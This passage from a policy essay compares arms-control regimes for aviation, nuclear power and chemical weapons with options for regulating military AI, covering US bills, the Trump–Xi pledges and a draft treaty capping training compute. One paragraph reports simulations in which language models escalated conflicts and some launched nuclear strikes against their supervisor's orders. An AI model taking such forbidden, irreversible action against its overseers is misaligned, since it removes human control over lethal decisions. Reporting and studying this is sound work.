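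Military force can interrupt even a working inspection regime. *One Year In*, a review of President Trump's nuclear policy, finds that the strikes on Iran in 2025 made it nearly impossible for inspectors to account fully for the country's civilian nuclear material. Inspectors of AI data centres would have the same problem if governments began to treat those sites as military targets.

### Chemical weapons, where one treaty covers armies and factories

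The early history of chemical weapons is much closer to that of AI. German companies were making chlorine and phosgene for the dye industry before the German army used them as weapons in 1915. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, was looking for a better insecticide when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. The company reported it to the army, which had a factory built to produce it.

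The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, exempts neither armed forces nor great powers. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. Article VI subjects the civilian chemical industry to declarations and inspections.

The chemical weapons treaty would not have worked well if it had covered only armies or only factories. With only military depots covered, a country could have destroyed its shells and had a civilian plant make more. Inspecting only factories would have achieved little, because armies already had tens of thousands of tonnes of poison.

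The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual-use chemicals through its definition of a weapon. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A country may therefore use phosgene to make plastics but not to fill artillery shells. The definition also covers toxic chemicals invented since the convention was signed in 1993.

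Since inspectors can't check intentions, the convention adds three lists of chemicals, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones:

| List | Example | Main civilian control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | At most one tonne of all such chemicals per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set quantities |
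| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, which industry uses in bulk | Lighter declarations and inspections, above higher quantities |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched armies destroy their stockpiles and, before the pandemic, visited about 240 industrial sites a year. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in the other's territory, including on military bases. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

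#### What made the treaty possible, and how long it took

By the 1980s, armies did not value chemical weapons highly. Gas masks and protective suits had made them less useful against prepared troops, the wind could blow the gas back, and the largest powers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Ageing shells were also expensive and dangerous to store. In 1985, eight years before the convention was signed, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical stockpile.

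Politics helped as well. Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with chemical weapons in the 1980s, which made the danger hard to ignore. The end of the Cold War made the Soviet Union willing to accept inspections it had long resisted. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush dropped American demands to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

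The chemical industry's main associations in the United States and Europe supported the treaty, which the industry might otherwise have blocked. Companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they helped design inspections that would protect trade secrets. They also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect. AI companies could have similar reasons to support a treaty, although one that banned some of their military sales would cost them much more than the chemical industry lost.

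Banning chemical weapons in stages was very slow. A 1925 protocol banned their use in war but allowed states to keep them. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because an agreement on them would be easier. The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and they finished 20 years later. The negotiators did eventually reach the harder agreement, which is encouraging for a staged approach, but Iraq carried out chemical attacks in the meantime.

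The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and required members to destroy their stockpiles within ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. The United States and Russia missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, completing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

#### Where members broke it

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks, including one on the town of Douma in 2018. Many industries need chlorine, so it isn't on any of the convention's three lists of controlled chemicals, and inspectors had no stock to count. In 2021, the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

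In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, which Russia denies. The agent was not on the convention's lists at the time either, but the general definition of chemical weapons in Article II covered it.

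Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to militaries did not prevent cheating, especially with small quantities of chemicals, but it made each attack a violation that an international body could investigate. Members also updated the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals after the Salisbury attack. If an army exempt from AI rules misused AI in a comparable way, it might break the law of war, but it would not break the AI rules, and inspectors enforcing those rules would have no reason to investigate.

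#### What would carry over to AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows soldiers to use chemicals for anything except poisoning people, so armies still have fuel and explosives. A treaty on AI could similarly ban particular uses, such as using a model to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and still allow AI for logistics and paperwork. That is more realistic than asking armies to give up AI.

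A ban on military AI would be much harder to verify than the ban on chemical weapons. A country that wants enough nerve agent for a war needs tonnes of precursors, corrosion-resistant equipment and shells to fill, and inspectors can take samples. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its instructions and in what it connects to. Each new copy of a model also costs almost nothing, whereas somebody has to produce every kilogram of nerve agent, even if a chemist shares the recipe.

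The military value of AI is an even bigger obstacle. Large powers gave up chemical weapons when their generals could do without them. The Pentagon now treats rapid adoption of AI as essential, so the reasoning that persuaded governments to agree to ban chemical weapons in 1993 would not persuade it today.

### Three cases do not make a law

Civilian rules did not grow into limits on what armed forces own in either aviation or nuclear power. Aviation gained one narrow rule after a disaster, and the cuts in nuclear arsenals came mostly from separate treaties that have now lapsed. This is only slight evidence against Trager and colleagues' hope that civilian AI rules will be a first step toward military ones. If each civilian regime had a one-in-three chance of growing to cover the military, two regimes would still both fail to do so about 44 percent of the time.

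The cases are also not a fair sample, because people remember treaties that states concluded and that lasted. Negotiations that tried to cover everybody and collapsed are less famous, and counting them would probably make a comprehensive regime look worse. No one can separate the effect of a treaty's scope from everything else that differed, either. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered armies, but it also had industry support and dealt with a weapon that was losing its value.

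Unlike AI models, none of the three technologies spreads by copying, and this difference may matter more than anything else in the comparison. Encryption software also spreads by copying, and the United States used to restrict its export as a munition. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, people abroad were soon using it, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of its controls on commercial encryption. Because these controls were one country's export rules rather than a treaty, they are weak evidence of how armies would respond to an agreement. But their history is a reason to doubt that either civilian or military rules could contain an AI model once its files were public.

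## Ways to keep the military part from being dropped

Civilian rules for aircraft and nuclear material did not lead to limits on armed forces by themselves, so governments that want to regulate military AI later will have to plan for it. They could negotiate it separately, agree with rivals to rule out a few of the worst uses, pass laws that bind their own forces, or sign one treaty that covers every owner of AI. They could also write the civilian law so that its military exclusion is narrow and temporary.

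### Separate talks that don't wait for each other

The UN already keeps its work on civilian and military AI on parallel tracks, an approach Trager and colleagues also favour. This way, a dispute over weapons can't hold up rules for chatbots. The EU would still have no AI Act if it had made the act depend on the talks on autonomous weapons.

However, success in regulating civilian AI does not pressure governments to regulate military AI, and diplomats can talk for years while armies field the weapons under discussion. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involved (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*).

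The military track could start with confidence-building measures, which are easier than limits. Fujimoto and Benz, who think it may be too early for AI arms control, suggest measures like those of the Cold War, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For instance, two armies could tell each other how they test AI, or give warning before an exercise with autonomous aircraft. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but both armies would remain free to build whatever they liked.

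### Agreements on the worst uses

Rivals who can't agree on military AI in general may still agree to limit a few uses that frighten them both. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own statement, and neither signed a binding text.

A month later Congress made human control of nuclear weapons official US policy. The wording, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, covers more than the decision to launch. For example, under the policy, AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities", which is how a missile crew knows that an order is genuine.

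The two governments seem to have added little to the Lima statements in 2025. Their officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026 (Kritski and Almeida's *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, 2026). In September Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

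It is hard to tell how much this pledge covers. Bessent also described it more narrowly, as an agreement that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Under that wording, a general could order an air campaign and let AI choose every target. The Chinese state news agency was even vaguer, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put something in writing.

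Nuclear launch is probably the easiest use to rule out, because a country has good reason to keep humans in charge of its own missiles whatever its rival does. So the promise mostly forbids something neither government was planning. It could matter more in a later crisis, when a government might find automatic retaliation attractive if it feared that a surprise attack would destroy its missiles before anyone could give an order.

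Experiments with language models are a reason to make the promise early. Fujimoto and Benz describe a simulation in which five models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflict at the start, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. We can't tell from a simulation how a military system would behave in a real crisis, but testing one in a real crisis would be too dangerous.

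The largest gap in a ban on AI launch decisions is that it doesn't cover the AI systems that inform those decisions. If an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but almost entirely on the basis of the AI's report. The two countries also can't easily check that the other is complying, because an inspector who understood a nuclear command system well enough to do so might also learn how to disable it.

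### Laws that bind a country's own forces

A government doesn't need a rival's consent to restrict its own army. The Pentagon has had an internal policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the area and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person controlling each shot.

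The Pentagon can waive the policy's review process when it has an urgent military need, and the president can order a new version. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI gave the department 90 days to update the policy and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Gallego's office.

A law would be harder to loosen. In 2026 several senators proposed one, hoping to get it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the bills, including these five:

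| Bill | Sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans three uses: nuclear launch decisions, tracking or targeting people in the United States, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Requires testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement |
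| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Requires records and audits of the most consequential uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires weapons that operators can understand, and records of targeting decisions |

People can support these measures and still favor military AI. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, begins by saying that the Pentagon must embrace AI "at speed and at scale".

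Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the weapon made no more errors than trained humans. This test is useful because error rates can be measured. In early trials, the Pentagon's targeting platform Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A weapon with those error rates would not qualify for the waiver.

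The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons and Reed bill into its draft of the NDAA in June. The draft contains Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. It would also require weapons to let operators intervene and to record how they selected targets, and require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses. However, the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon has also requested a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the weapons.

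The House passed a looser version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. A separate bipartisan House bill would write human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

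Congress had not finished the act by early December. Party leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill to get both passed, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

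#### What the American bills leave open

Critics worry most about the word "appropriate". One expert told Responsible Statecraft that requiring appropriate human judgment without defining it could make Slotkin's bill "meaningless". Another thought the exceptions were strict but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

The bills also focus on the decision to use force and cover little of the work that leads up to it. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If one team had reviewed them one at a time, it would have had less than 90 seconds for each. A human could approve every strike at that pace without having time to question any of them. No bill limits the pace, and none systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the likely harm to civilians before it deploys an AI system.

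An American law would not bind China or Russia. National law therefore works best for rules that an army can follow without falling behind rivals that don't, such as testing a weapon in snow before using it in snow. If a rule seemed to give an enemy an advantage, the government might drop it in the first war.

#### The British debate

Britain is having a similar argument, though the country depends more on foreign technology. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed in September. The British government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

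Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how British forces use AI. They also describe a fear in Westminster that the United States could switch off technology that British forces rely on. That dependence would make a testing law harder to apply, because if an American supplier refused to show British testers how its system worked, ministers would have to give up either the system or the test.

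### One treaty for every owner of AI

A comprehensive regime would leave no exempt sector for risky work to move into. One detailed draft of such a regime accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, will kill everybody if anyone builds it, whether the builder is a company or an army.

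*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has no military exemption. Each state promises not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Trager and colleagues would require a licence for training above that size, but the draft bans it almost completely. A new international agency could approve exceptions for purposes such as medicine.

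The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ operations. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must first report it to the agency and hand over the code, and smaller runs need no approval.

The draft can apply these limits to any owner because large training runs need many specialised chips. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a data centre that the state had declared. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. States would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

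An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would take two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. That is too slow to be much use for secretly training a large new model. But the same chips could reach the lower limit for further training in about 73 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, so it would take longer in practice, but a military laboratory could probably still break the lower limit within a year by secretly retraining a model it already had.

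Tracking chips is also hard. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped provide China with advanced chips that US export rules restrict. Inspectors under a treaty would have more powers than American export officials, but they would also have to find chips bought before the treaty took effect.

The draft is aimed at superintelligence and does little about other military dangers. An army could train a small vision model for an autonomous drone without telling anyone and keep using existing models to choose targets.

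A bigger obstacle is that the leading powers don't want to stop. The 10²⁴ limit would stop both companies and armies from training anything like today's best models. Kritski and Almeida write that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to slow down, because each fears giving the other an advantage. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

#### Why military sites are the hard part

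Inspecting a company's data centre may expose trade secrets, but inspecting an army's may reveal which targets it is studying or how its weapons recognise them. The location of an army's computers is also sensitive, because possible enemies could use it to decide where to bomb. The draft treaty requires states to declare these locations in a register, and it also lets members attack AI hardware, as a last resort, to stop prohibited work.

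Some checks would reveal less about armed forces than a full inspection would. The simplest is to count chips at the factory. Suppose factories had made 10 million chips and inspectors had found 9 million in civilian data centres. Armed forces could then have at most 1 million, and inspectors would not have had to enter a base. This method gives only an upper limit, which would be too low if the count missed older chips.

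The draft would also slow the connections between chips as a check. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group can run the finished model. With slow connections, an army could keep using its models but would find it very hard to train a large one. Inspectors would have to confirm that the connections stayed slow, but wouldn't have to read any files. They could also measure a building's electricity use and heat, which partly reveal how hard the chips are working.

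Rerunning a sample of the army's computing jobs would provide better evidence, but the agency would need the code and data, and an army would resist this check more than any other. The draft lets the agency treat sites differently according to their importance to national security. However, if the agency can't verify what the chips are doing, the state must switch them off. Many governments would probably refuse to join on those terms.

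The draft provides for inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each one, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. An army could hardly empty a large data centre in a day, particularly since inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site, but it could easily delete a model. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to find hidden chips than hidden software.

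The checks that avoid reading files could help enforce a limit on training, but not a rule that a human must approve each strike.

### Clauses that stop a civilian law from staying civilian-only

Lawmakers who can't regulate armed forces yet can still choose how to write the exclusion. Here is an invented example of a broad one:

> This Act does not apply to AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes.

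A government could use that sentence to exempt an army's payroll software, and the exemption would last until someone repealed it. A better version might read:

A civilian AI act could exempt an AI system only while the armed forces use it to plan or carry out military operations, which would not include administration, recruitment, health care or policing. Developers would keep their duties under the act for any model they also supply to civilian customers. The defence minister would have to issue standards for exempt systems, and the armed forces would have to follow them. The standards for testing, record-keeping and incident reporting would have to be at least as strict as those in the act. The minister could waive a standard only in writing, for a named system and a fixed period, and would have to report any waiver or serious incident within 30 days to a committee of legislators with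 security clearance. Each report would have to include a public summary and could include a classified annex. The exemption would expire three years after the act took effect unless the legislature renewed it after a public review. Nobody could use an exempt system for any other purpose until the regulator had confirmed that it complied with the act, so the armed forces would have to keep the records the regulator would need, from the start of development.

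The first paragraph defines the exclusion by what the armed forces do with a system. The number of users would be a poor basis for it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a 2025 US law requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, but defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year. Some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. The new wording also brings intelligence agencies under the Act. A legislature that wanted to exempt them would have to do so explicitly, and could attach the same conditions.

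The second paragraph can require equally careful testing but not identical safety rules, because an army buys some systems in order to hurt people. The obvious weakness is that the ministry decides whether it has met its own standards. The Pentagon has a similar task under the 2025 law. It must finish a framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess the major ones by January 2028, but Congress set no minimum level of performance for them.

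The third paragraph is modelled on another part of that law. When the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days why it did so and how long it expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that it should also have to report any extension, so that a temporary waiver can't last for years without Congress knowing. The fixed period in the sample clause has the same purpose. Legislators who read a classified annex can't tell the public what it contains, but they can question the minister in private and vote to cut funding.

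The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed American rules for autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to update them. The risk is that a busy Congress does nothing and the safeguards disappear. In the sample clause, the exemption expires instead, so the ministry has to ask for its renewal and give reasons. Legislators may still renew it every three years without much thought, particularly during a war.

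The last paragraph deals with the border guards who reuse an army's drone software. It addresses the complaint that regulators who first see a military system at that stage can no longer find out how its developers collected the data. The paragraph would probably need an exception for emergencies, since a relief agency can't wait for a regulator during a flood.

No government seems to have adopted all five clauses together. The EU probably could not impose the second and third on national armies, because its founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, but national parliaments could. Defence ministries often accept a civilian law because it exempts them, so the main risk is that a government that disliked these clauses would block the whole law. Lawmakers who had to drop some of them should probably keep the reports and the expiry date, which place little burden on an army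 and make the exemption hard to forget.

Governments can combine most of these options, and the best place to start depends on which danger worries them most:

| Main danger | Most suitable option | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by private groups | Civilian rules now, with military talks on a parallel track | Tools that criminals steal from exempt agencies |
| Accidents in military systems | National law, or a civilian law with the five clauses | Other countries' forces |
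| Unlawful killing by AI weapons | National law now, and a treaty on autonomous weapons | States that accept neither |
| Nuclear escalation | A narrow agreement between nuclear powers | AI in warning and targeting |
| Loss of control over very powerful AI | A comprehensive limit on chips and training | Hidden chips and models that already exist |
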